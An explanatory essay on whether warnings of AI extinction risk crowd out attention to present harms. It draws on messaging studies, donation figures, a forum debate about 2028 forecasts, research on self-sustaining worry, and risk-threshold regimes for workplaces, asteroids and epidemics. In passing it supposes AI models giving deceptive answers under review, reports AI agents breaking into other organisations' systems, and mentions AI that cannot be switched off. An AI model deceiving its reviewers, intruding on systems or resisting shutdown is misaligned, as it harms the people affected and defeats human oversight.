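Some campaigners think extinction interests the public too little to take much attention from other problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. It was written by staff of the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stronger AI rules, and of two other organisations. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. In a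 separate Seismic survey in June 2025, about 2,000 people in each of five countries ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer several reasons. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and engage more readily with dangers that resemble something in their own lives. For example, Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until the press reported suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025.

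Campaigners looking for an effective message ran these tests, so other researchers should repeat them before anyone relies on the results. But the campaigners are not hostile to the idea of existential risk. They say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they were surprised that so few others felt the same. Their tests also predate the autumn of 2026, when a third of Americans saw a high risk of extinction. A message can spread widely without persuading people to act, as warnings of climate doom did, so a subject that mobilises nobody might still take up much of the news.

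They advise campaigning on jobs and children to build support for laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. Such campaigns would bring more attention to present harms, but not necessarily more help. For example, a law that makes AI companies test their systems for dangerous capabilities wouldn't help a truck driver who has lost his job to AI find work.

### Laws, staff and money

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful examination of what institutions do. It reconstructs the argument from statements by critics, including Thorstad, who has argued that AI companies talk about extinction to look responsible while avoiding pressure over the harm they already do. Swoboda and colleagues take the critics to believe that this talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling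 for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. The argument also needs the premise that these four effects take attention from present harms.

Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the alarm. They also point out that executives had the money and connections to dominate debates long before anyone talked about extinction by AI, and that the tobacco and energy industries generally used such influence to play risks down. Companies also can't easily steer discussion away from a present harm that is embarrassing their brand. When Google's Gemini model produced historically inaccurate images in 2024, the company's chief executive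 called them unacceptable and took the feature offline.

Their evidence about politicians came mainly from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. That example is now out of date, because in September 2025 he signed a law requiring the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. About two weeks later he signed a law on companion chatbots, with protections for children and for users who talk about suicide. So California kept regulating present harms after it began regulating catastrophic risks.

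Swoboda and colleagues argue that the four effects, even if all were real, would not necessarily take attention from present harms. A rule aimed at current systems can also make future ones safer, so the two causes can help each other. They accept that some trade-offs remain. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so a regulator focused on catastrophe might neglect it.

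They make a good case that critics have not proved their charge. Proving the charge false would be harder, because attention to present harms, though rising, might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's co-authors, also works for the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

Critics have since gained two better examples. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. With limited staff, the institute had to choose, and it chose the more extreme dangers. But those included cyberattacks and other crimes as well as chemical and biological weapons, so fear of extinction alone is unlikely to explain the choice.

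The other example comes from the United States. The Pulse of NH reports that after the warnings of September 2026, President Trump met the heads of several technology companies and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. This looks much like the self-regulation that critics had predicted, but Trump would probably have preferred it even without the warnings, since he has called them a hoax and opposes slowing AI down. According to the Los Angeles Times, some executives were meanwhile asking for a slowdown so that government rules could catch up, which is the opposite of what critics say they do.

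Money is easier to compare than attention. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, estimated that the world put $1.9 trillion into cutting emissions and adapting to climate change in 2023. Most of this was investment in things such as solar farms and electric cars, which are worth building for other reasons too, so donations make a fairer comparison. The ClimateWorks Foundation estimated that foundations and individuals gave between $9.3 billion and $15.8 billion in 2023 to limit climate change. Rough tallies for 2023 and 2024 put donations for AI safety at around $100 million a year. These tallies exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, and donations have probably grown since.

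On those figures, climate donors would have had only about 1% less to spend on the climate if every dollar given to AI safety had come from them. American state and local governments spent about $135 billion on police in 2021, nearly all of it from taxpayers, so the effect on policing would be too small to notice. Spending on existential risk could compete seriously for public money if governments adopted programmes on the scale that Shulman and Thornley or Jones propose, but none has so far.

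A small shift in funding could still hurt groups that work on AI's present harms, because they often depend on grants of about a million dollars and could close if they lost one. In 2023, at least, their funding was growing. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of about $570,000 over five years. In November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

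Governments can raise taxes or borrow to take on a new problem, but a donor with a fixed sum has to take the money from another cause. If Greaves and MacAskill's argument persuades someone to move $4,000 from malaria bednets to AI research, then by their own benchmark, one person whom the money would have saved dies of malaria. Whether that was a mistake depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the $4,000 does to prevent it, which experiments on headlines can't measure.

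## How a worry can sustain itself

A self-sustaining worry persists or grows whatever happens to the danger it is about. In June 2025, *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggested that this might be true of the alarm about AI on LessWrong, a forum used by many of the people most alarmed about it. Its author, known there as Val, had belonged to the community since 2011. He thought there was a real concern about AI, and he had ordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But he agreed with a friend who had compared the community's talk of doom to a Shepard tone, a repeating loop of sound that seems to rise in pitch forever.

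He expected people to admit in 2028 that their forecasts had been a little early, but still say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, was coming soon. His parents had heard similar warnings all their lives. When they were young, people told them that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s. Later warnings were about overpopulation, the millennium bug and the end of the Mayan calendar in 2012.

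Val offers a psychological explanation, which he presents as speculation. He suggests that many people in the community suffered some distress as infants, before they had words for it, and that it still affects how they see the world. When they describe a terrifying future and others agree, they feel heard but not comforted, so they describe something worse. Val has no evidence about anyone's infancy, and he accepts that people who are confident in their reasoning about AI may dismiss his idea as a distraction that is hard to disprove. Even if he is right about their feelings, they could still be right about the danger.

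His criticism of their tactics is easier to assess. He writes that for about twenty years the community has tried to frighten people into giving money, recruiting others or doing research. He thinks this makes sense in an emergency such as a house fire but is a bad strategy for a danger that develops over decades, because nobody can stay alarmed for that long. He would rather people agreed on a good future and worked towards it. In Sinclair and colleagues' climate experiment, however, imagining a good future did not significantly increase people's intentions to act.

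### A date for thinking again

Val proposed that if the situation in 2028 "feels basically like it does today", the community should pause and reconsider its focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, which automatically sells a share if its price falls to a chosen level. An investor places the order in advance because she may not think clearly while she is losing money. Val chose 2028 because of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, in which AI companies automate their own research and the danger becomes acute within a few years.

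Val admitted that he couldn't define "basically like it does today", whereas a stop-loss order specifies a price. He also foresaw that if the events in *AI 2027* don't happen, its supporters could use the excuse that the warning prevented them. He therefore asked the forum to decide beforehand how it would tell a successful warning from a mistaken one.

Several people replied that 2028 was too early. One wrote that most people with fairly short forecasts thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037, so a quiet start to 2028 would be unsurprising under about 80% of recorded predictions. It would count heavily against anyone who was nearly certain of an early date, but only slightly against people who thought one was possible. Suppose someone is evenly split between two views, one giving AGI a 20% chance of arriving before 2028 and the other giving it no chance. If it doesn't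 arrive by then, her confidence in the first view should fall only from 50% to 44%. If the first view had given a 90% chance, her confidence in it should fall to 9%.

Few forecasters were that certain. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, replied that he had honestly expected AGI that soon. By the time of the discussion he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, about a year later than he had forecast a year before. Another commenter pointed out that outsiders mostly see the most dramatic forecasts, so people alarmed by those should reconsider if 2028 is quiet. The person who had suggested 2032 to 2037 agreed that coverage favoured early dates, but defended some of that emphasis because an early arrival is the case that requires action now.

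Another commenter argued that if AGI arrives late, the forecasters were wrong about timing, but we learn almost nothing about whether people can control it. The most direct evidence would be a superintelligence that did no harm, and the commenter compared waiting for that to pulling a trigger to find out whether a gun is loaded. Safer evidence would be signs that each advance needs ever more computing power, or that AI research slows down even though capable coding software is widely used. A long delay might still reduce the danger if people used the time well, and one participant said an extra decade would leave them much less worried.

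Val answered that he was instead asking what people would observe if distress, rather than a sound estimate, was driving their talk of doom. Forecasts that kept slipping would be some evidence of that, but he thought this was a slow and unreliable test. Another commenter's history gives a better one. In the mid-2000s this person expected superintelligence between 2035 and 2045, moved away from that forecast by 2018 because progress was too slow, and returned to it after the models behind ChatGPT appeared. This is only one person's account, but the worry it describes changed with the evidence, shrinking when progress disappointed and growing when it resumed.

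### Where the forecasts stand in October 2026

In the 2025 discussion, a commenter mentioned that the forecast for "weakly general AI" on the forecasting site Metaculus was January 2027. By late July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions on AGI gave a date of 23 August 2028. The date had moved back by about 19 months in little more than a year, so it was further away than when Val wrote, as he had predicted. However, the question depends on particular tests, so its date can slip even while AI improves quickly in other ways. The same list gave October 2032 for the "first general AI system", a more demanding question. That date is at the start of the period the commenter thought most likely.

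Epoch AI, a research group, reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. One participant in the 2025 discussion said that fast-growing revenue at the AI companies would be an early sign that no slowdown was coming. Sherwood News put OpenAI's annualised revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion, and The Business Times put it at over $40 billion in August 2026. AI agents are also now breaking into other organisations' systems, so the start of 2028 is unlikely to feel much like June 2025. Val's condition for reconsidering will probably not be met, although the forecast dates are slipping as he expected.

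Exhaustion is a reason to slow down that doesn't depend on any forecast. One commenter, who had chosen to be calmer partly because of burnout, advised most people to relax now and work harder as the critical time approaches. The commenter argued that working flat out until 2028 and then relaxing would be backwards. Val agreed, but had not thought people would accept a call to slow down immediately. Another commenter said that output suffers beyond 40 hours a week and that people can exceed this for only about 12 weeks. Someone who had kept up long hours for far longer doubted it. Another thought burnout comes from unrewarded effort, which would make it a particular hazard for people trying to prevent a disaster who can't see whether their work is helping.

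### Seeing more of what has become rare

Psychologists have found a simpler way for concern to outlast a problem. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue half of the range. After 200 dots, the researchers gradually reduced that share to 6% for some participants. By the end, these participants were calling some dots blue that they had earlier said were not. People who kept seeing the same mixture hardly changed their answers.

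The effect was hard to prevent. It still appeared when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when they made the change suddenly. It also appeared when they told participants to keep their answers consistent and offered $10 to the five who did so best.

Levari and colleagues then tested more complicated judgements. They showed people 800 computer-generated faces and asked whether each person was a threat. As threatening faces became rarer, participants began to see threats in faces they had earlier judged harmless. In another experiment, participants reviewed 240 proposals for scientific studies. When clearly unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Levari and colleagues conclude that people who reduce a social problem may not notice their success, because they judge each new case against the conditions they have helped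 to improve.

The dot and face experiments were small, with 21 and 48 Harvard students respectively. In other tasks, rarity has the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that when people search for targets, such as weapons in X-rays of suitcases, they usually miss a larger share of them as they become rarer, because people grow less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. A safety inspector who rarely finds anything wrong could therefore become too suspicious or not suspicious enough, depending on the task.

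The warning signs of human extinction can become rarer, even though extinction itself can't, since it has never happened. Suppose reviewers at an AI company look for deceptive answers. If the worst deception disappears, they may begin to flag evasive answers that they would once have passed, and so report as much deception as before. The company's executives would then see no progress, even though deception had declined.

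Widening a category can also be sensible. As air crashes became less common, investigators paid more attention to near misses and learned from them. The mistake is to compare this year's count with an earlier one that used a narrower standard. The reviewers could check whether their standard has widened by rejudging some old answers mixed in with the new ones.

### How repetition makes a danger seem likelier

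People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how it can turn one frightening story into a widespread belief. As people repeat the story, the danger comes to mind more easily, so more people think it likely and talk about it, which makes it easier still to recall.

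Two social pressures can help a worry sustain itself. People who know little about a subject sensibly learn from what others seem to believe, which can start an "informational cascade". Others may have doubts but keep quiet to avoid disapproval, which helps start a "reputational cascade".

An informational cascade can make agreement look far better supported than it is. Suppose people take turns saying whether they think a danger is real. Each has a private clue with a two-thirds chance of being right, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows her own clue. If the first two people say the danger is real, the third should agree even if her own clue suggests otherwise, because she can infer that both of their clues pointed to danger and outweigh hers. Everyone after her should do the same. A hundred people may therefore agree based on only two clues, and there is a 1 in 9 chance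 that the first two people were both wrong.

Kuran and Sunstein's longest example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, that stood beside more than 21,000 tons of buried chemical waste. In 1976 the old canal overflowed after heavy rain, and the local newspaper began to report residents' fears. Early in 1978 the EPA confirmed low levels of carcinogens in some basements but said that the levels weren't threatening and the water was safe. Lois Gibbs, a resident, read the newspaper's stories in June and began going door to door to organise protests. That August, the state's health commissioner declared an emergency, and President Carter soon declared another.

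Within days, scientists re-examining the evidence suggested that officials had overstated the danger, but the fear grew. People who questioned alarming health studies risked being accused of joining a cover-up. In May 1980 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on a study that reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, before other scientists had reviewed it. Carter then ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Later that year, Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites across the country, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion for this. In 1987, Americans ranked hazardous waste sites as the country's worst environmental problem, ahead of the thinning ozone layer.

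Kuran and Sunstein thought no one had proven that Love Canal was ever a significant risk to anyone, and cited follow-up studies that found no abnormal health trends. But *Reproductive Outcomes among Former Love Canal Residents* (Austin, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2011) found that more children than expected were born prematurely there before the evacuation. The residents had concluded from poor evidence that the waste was dangerous, but that did not mean it was harmless.

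Val's community might be in a local cascade, which Kuran and Sunstein say can form within a small group of activists. This would explain, without any theory about their infancy, why its members keep confirming one another's fears. It would also mean that a roomful of people who give AI a 10% chance of killing everyone is much weaker evidence than the same number of people who reached that estimate separately. But some members, such as Hubinger, have private knowledge of advanced AI, and Kuran and Sunstein expect well-informed people to resist cascades better than others.

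A cascade can also spread a true belief. Kuran and Sunstein grant that campaigners often do good by overcoming "public torpor" about neglected problems, and they cite the movement for black civil rights as a social change in which cascades played a part. In *Precautions against What?* (2005), Sunstein complains that availability makes some risks stand out "whatever their actual magnitude". When we know a cascade is under way, we should give less weight to how many people agree and more to what the first few of them knew.

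### Emergencies that presidents keep renewing

Some political scientists study how calling something a threat gives people power. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes a process called "securitisation". It begins when someone, usually with some authority, says that the survival of something people value, such as a nation or its way of life, is under threat. If the audience accepts this, leaders can justify measures that would normally break the rules, such as secrecy or rule by decree. An "existential threat" in this sense need not endanger humanity, and securitisation can happen whether the threat is real or invented.

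American presidents can use emergency powers with unusual ease. According to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*, a president can declare a national emergency without approval from Congress, and no law defines what an emergency is. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) recalls Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

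Congress has already tried to limit how long emergencies last. The journalist Becky Little recounts that in 1973 a Senate committee found four old emergencies still in force, including one Franklin Roosevelt declared over the banks in 1933. Congress ended them with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that under this law, a new emergency expires after a year unless the president issues a notice renewing it, which the president can do every year.

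The number of national emergencies in force has grown anyway. It was 31 in January 2019 (Fortune, 2019) and 38 in February 2021 (Federation of American Scientists [FAS], 2021). The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Judging by their dates and renewals, at least 47 were still in force.

The oldest emergency dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property after Iranian students took Americans hostage at the embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but President Trump renewed the emergency in November 2025. Carter's successors have also given old emergencies new justifications. President Clinton declared a separate emergency in 1995 in an order about Iran's oil industry. The White House (2026) renewed it, citing Iran's "campaign of regional aggression"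 and support for terrorist groups. Another emergency began in 2003 to protect a development fund for Iraq. President Obama ended its main provisions in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026.

Few Americans worry about the Development Fund for Iraq. These emergencies persist because presidents find them useful and can easily renew them, and most impose sanctions on foreigners rather than restrictions on voters. Some of the dangers are also real, since Iran and the United States are still enemies. These emergencies are therefore mainly evidence that exceptional powers can outlast the fear that first justified them, and weaker evidence on whether fear can outlast a danger. Emergencies that affect the public more directly may end sooner. The 2009 swine flu declaration seems to have lapsed because nobody renewed it, and Congress ended the Covid emergency in April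 2023, about three years after it began.

Warnings of extinction from AI have not yet led to emergency powers, partly because the most important member of the audience, President Trump, calls them a hoax. If a later president accepted the warnings, any resulting powers could last for decades, and so could the danger that Cremer and Kemp call response risk. Some people who want action on a severe danger oppose declaring an emergency for similar reasons. FAS mentions that Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center argued against declaring one over climate change, even though the threat is real.

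### Fears that a discovery can settle

Some fears do end when researchers answer the question behind them. Schliesser (2026) gives the example of the solar system in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*. Ancient Stoics such as Seneca expected worlds to end in recurring catastrophes. After Isaac Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687, nobody knew whether the planets' pull on one another would eventually destabilize their orbits. Eighteenth-century mathematicians developed new methods to find out, and the dread faded after they concluded that the solar system was more stable than people had feared.

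Schliesser acknowledges that the answer was provisional. Jacques Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau ran about 2,500 computer simulations of the planets' future for a 2009 paper in *Nature*. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit became so stretched that the planet could collide with Venus or the Sun within five billion years. Almost nobody worries about this, probably because it is so far in the future. Schliesser similarly thinks that how people feel about a process depends greatly on its timescale and on whether anyone could act in time.

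He thinks climate change and AI are different because "no likely discoverable set of facts could dissipate the dread". People disagree about who should pay for climate change, how much risk to accept and what kind of society to live in, and no measurement can settle those disagreements. He expects AI systems to build their own successors, while people cannot follow what a system is doing quickly enough to catch a threat. He concludes that politics has to intervene in both cases, but people disagree about how.

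Research can still reduce these fears. Ord's estimate of existential risk from climate change fell partly because scientists narrowed the range of likely warming. The commenters who answered Val named findings about computing power and the pace of research that would reassure them about AI. Neither kind of finding would remove the fear altogether, but Schliesser sets a high standard by asking for facts that would. His argument fits dangers that depend on human choices better than natural ones such as asteroids.

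Schliesser observes that people dread nuclear war much less than they once did. No discovery settled whether the danger had passed, and he is not certain that the threat of mutual destruction prevented a war. Thousands of nuclear weapons remain, and Ord thought in 2024 that the risk had risen. People can evidently lose their fear of a danger even when it has not decreased.

### When nothing goes wrong

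Complacency can sustain itself as easily as worry can. Before the shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, NASA engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after several flights. Because every shuttle had come home, managers judged the damage acceptable. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, whereas many engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

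Before *Challenger*'s last launch, shuttles had flown 24 times without disaster. If the engineers were right, the chance of that was 79%. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should have lowered her confidence in the engineers only from 50% to 44%, the same small change as in the example of a quiet 2028. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

Every safe year is therefore some evidence of safety, but usually less than it feels like, and less still when the danger is changing. Decades without an engineered pandemic are weak evidence about a time when many more people can engineer a virus. Extinction risk is also hard to judge from the past because people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived, however dangerous that history was. They may underestimate how often extinction-level disasters happen, an effect that Milan Ćirković,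 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

The processes that sustain worry can also reduce it. In one of Levari and colleagues' experiments, participants stopped calling some of the less obvious blue dots blue when blue dots became more common. Similarly, if serious accidents with AI become frequent, people may stop counting the milder ones as warnings. Reassurance can also spread by repetition, and an official who fears being called an alarmist may keep her doubts to herself.

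Preventing a disaster can weaken support for preventing the next one. In 2006 California bought three mobile hospitals and a large stock of respirators and ventilators in case of a pandemic. No severe pandemic came, and in 2011, facing a large budget deficit, the state stopped paying to maintain equipment that it would need in full in 2020. The deficit was a real reason for the cut, but governors also find it hard to defend spending on equipment that nobody has used.

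Val's parents counted the millennium bug among the false alarms they had lived through. Before 2000, governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion on fixing computers that might misread the new date, and very little went wrong. Programmers had found and corrected many real faults, but to someone who never saw the repairs, there seemed to have been nothing to repair. Still, some countries that had prepared much less also escaped serious trouble, so at least part of the spending was probably unnecessary. If a danger would strike the whole world at once, there is no unprepared country to compare with, and people may never learn whether their precautions worked or were not needed.

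## Setting a threshold for acting on any problem

People can be too frightened or too calm for reasons unrelated to the danger, so a society should decide in advance what would make it act. *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood*, a 2022 forum post, argues that people worn out by constant crises will take a new one seriously only if it is plausible, avoidable and massive in its consequences. Its author was fairly optimistic about AI and had lost patience with forum members who treated disaster as almost certain. Applied to AI, the post's rule is that the chance of doom should be above 5% if nobody acts and below 95% if people do.

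The thinking behind the numbers is sensible, because nobody can prepare for every remote possibility and people who face certain ruin may as well enjoy the time they have left. But the rule gives strange answers for a danger that would kill all 8 billion people, as the table shows.

| Risk without action | Risk with action | Passes the rule? | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Yes | None |
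| 50% | 47% | Yes | 240 million |
| 4% | 1% | No | 240 million |
| 99% | 96% | No | 240 million |

Some people think a danger is equally likely with or without action. One commenter under the post gave humanity a 15% chance of avoiding doom, "action or no action". An 85% risk either way satisfies the rule, although the commenter didn't know who could act or what they should do.

The author doesn't apply the rule consistently either. The post also calls the collapse of the living world a crisis, and says that even a 1% chance of a dead Earth, well below the 5% threshold, "would still be a legitimate case for crisis thinking". This exception is reasonable because the stakes are so high, but it means that a fixed percentage can't be the whole test.

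Other commenters objected to the words "action" and "no action". One pointed out that if nobody took any action to build advanced AI, it couldn't kill anyone, so the risk without action is zero. Another complained that "action" covers both measures that might work and measures that merely feel helpful. Some could do harm. For example, strict rules for American laboratories might let less careful Chinese ones get ahead. To apply any threshold, people therefore have to name a particular measure and compare it with what would happen without it.

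A better rule weighs the change that the measure brings, the stakes and the cost. Counted in lives, the measure is worth taking if:

fall in risk × people at risk > lives the measure costs + lives the same money would save elsewhere

Suppose a donor can spend $1 billion on reducing a risk of extinction or on malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000. The bednets would save 250,000 people, or 1 in 32,000 of everyone alive, so the donor should choose reducing extinction risk only if the money would lower that risk by more than 1 in 32,000. An American agency using the official value of a statistical life would spend the same $1 billion for a much smaller reduction in risk, about 1 in 4.8 million for each American.

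Timing also matters, because a government that waits until a danger is obvious may reach its threshold for alarm when no useful measure is left. One commenter imagined a climate disaster a week away, when everybody finally agrees that something must be done but the chance to prevent it passed twenty years earlier.

### Britain's bands of tolerable risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, first published an account of tolerable risk in February 1988. It was responding to Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Sizewell. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extends the approach to all hazards and sorts risks into three bands.

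| Yearly risk of death for one person | Band | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable | Stop the activity unless someone can make it safer |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable | Reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable, and review it |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Usually nothing more |

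The limit for the public is stricter because other people impose the risk on them. For comparison, a person's risk of dying from any cause averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime.

Most decisions concern risks in the middle band. HSE traces the meaning of "reasonably practicable" to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine's owners should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The judges weighed the risk against the cost of the measures needed to remove it, and gave that cost less weight when the risk was greater. The bands therefore combine a fixed limit, which protects each individual whatever the benefits to others, with a comparison of costs and benefits for risks below that limit.

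Over a century, a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 1%. If HSE's limits applied to existential risk, Ord's 10% for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics would both be unacceptable. His 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and for climate change would be tolerable, provided that governments did whatever was reasonably practicable. His 1 in 10,000 for all natural causes together would sit exactly on the line below which HSE usually asks for nothing more. (His figures include disasters that people survive, so the comparison is only approximate.)

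But for AI, the band depends on whose guess officials use. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, or about 1 in 2,600 a year, which falls in the unacceptable band. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, or about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is tolerable. British inspectors can measure the risk on farms and building sites by counting deaths, but no such count can settle this disagreement.

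Even in ordinary industry, HSE admits, "these limits rarely bite". In 1999–2000 about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Public concern often matters more. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began to license companies that run adventure activities for the young, although such activities had caused few deaths. HSE accepts public concern as a legitimate reason for stricter rules, but people who worry that the public fears the wrong things would want to exclude it from the decision.

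The bands also measure danger to one person at a time, so a thousand separate deaths count the same as a thousand deaths in one explosion. HSE has a separate rule for major industrial sites, under which an accident that could kill 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Scaling this limit in proportion to 8 billion deaths would allow extinction no more than once in 800 billion years, about 60 times the age of the universe. Nobody could show that any powerful technology is that safe. HSE sensibly says that the rule applies directly only to industrial sites.

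Regulators can sometimes avoid probabilities by asking how a machine would fail. HSE would refuse to license a reactor of the kind that exploded at Chernobyl, because under certain conditions, boiling in its cooling water could speed up the nuclear reaction, which would boil off more water. Inspectors can reject a design that makes its own failures worse, even if they don't know how often those failures would happen. An AI regulator could similarly reject a system that nobody can switch off, even if people haven't agreed on the chance of extinction.

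### Asteroid warnings

Astronomers have clearer thresholds for acting on asteroids because they can calculate orbits. SMPAG, a group of space agencies that plans missions to deflect asteroids, works with the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which tracks them. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) sets out three thresholds.

| Action | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
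|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | Above 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Start planning on the ground | Above 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| Start planning space missions | Above 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

SMPAG chose a 1% threshold as a compromise between being too alarmist and warning too late. Mission planning starts at a lower probability than emergency planning on the ground because a spacecraft may need decades of preparation, while emergency planners first need to know roughly where the asteroid might land.

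The network first used its warning level for the asteroid 2024 YR4. A telescope in Chile found it on 27 December 2024, and a month later its chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1%. The network's notice of 29 January 2025, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), put the chance at 1.3%. The asteroid was probably 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. According to the notice, telescopes could gather more information until early April and again from June 2028. WBHM's *Astronomers are tracking an asteroid that could hit Earth in 2032* reports that such notices are meant to get astronomers to collect as much information as possible.

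On 4 February the network's steering committee agreed to issue another notice if the chance of impact rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view in the spring, according to its minutes (IAWN, 2025). The chance climbed to 3.1% on 18 February, then fell below 1% by 21 February and to 0.004% two days later. The network gave the all-clear on 24 February in its *Final Notification* (IAWN, 2025).

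The chance of impact rose to 3.1% because of how these estimates are made. As astronomers narrow down an asteroid's possible paths, the Earth takes up a larger share of those that remain, until none of them hits it. The network had said in January that the chance might reach a couple of tens of per cent but would more likely fall below 1%. People who saw only the headlines in mid-February could have wrongly concluded that the danger was steadily growing. An exit condition written in advance protected the astronomers from that mistake and from any temptation to keep the warning in force longer than necessary.

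SMPAG also used some judgement. In late January its steering committee decided it was too early to start work on a mission, even though the chance of impact was above 1% and the asteroid might well have been over 50 metres. Later observations put the size at about 60 metres. IAWN's *2024 YR4* reports that in March 2026 astronomers also ruled out a collision with the Moon.

Read literally, the 1% rule has the same fault as the forum post's 5%, because it ignores how many people could die. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide with a 0.5% chance of killing everyone would not trigger a formal warning, even though the expected death toll would be 40 million. Astronomers would surely raise the alarm anyway, and they have other scales that take size into account. The rule also assumes that more observation will settle the question. With AI, more observation may leave experts just as divided, and the danger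 changes as companies build new systems.

### Health emergencies

Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international emergency over an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. WHO doesn't use a fixed probability or number of deaths as the threshold. Governments must report an outbreak to WHO if they judge that it meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The director-general takes advice from a committee of outside experts before declaring an emergency.

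This lets WHO act while the toll is still small. News On AIR's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda a public health emergency* (2026) reports that WHO declared the emergency in May 2026, after just over 300 suspected cases and 88 deaths. WHO decided the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm. By mid-November, Congo had had more than 11,300 cases and 5,500 deaths, with 400 to 500 new infections a week, according to Anews' *WHO says Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains public health emergency* (2026). The 88 deaths in May were less than 2% of the later total, so waiting for even a thousand deaths would have meant acting far too late.

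WHO declares an Ebola outbreak in a country over once 42 days have passed without a new confirmed case after the last patient leaves care. Xinhua's *WHO, Africa CDC declare end of Ebola outbreak in Uganda* (2026) explains that this is twice the longest time Ebola takes to cause symptoms, so an undetected chain of infection is unlikely. Uganda, which had 20 confirmed cases and two deaths, met this threshold on 27 August. Uganda's government had declared the outbreak over before the 42 days were up, and WHO defended the decision, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026).

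The international emergency has no such number, and WHO kept it in force in November because Congo's outbreak was still spreading. Its temporary recommendations to governments expire after three months unless the director-general renews them, so experts review the emergency regularly. But regular review doesn't guarantee an end. WHO declared an emergency over polio in 2014 and was still renewing it in 2025, while the virus continued to circulate. The Africa Centres for Disease Control has its own emergency over Ebola. allAfrica's *Ebola Response Shows Progress, but Outbreak Remains a Continental Emergency* reports that the agency's expert group wanted to keep that in force too, but to measure progress against "clearly defined criteria" for winding it down.

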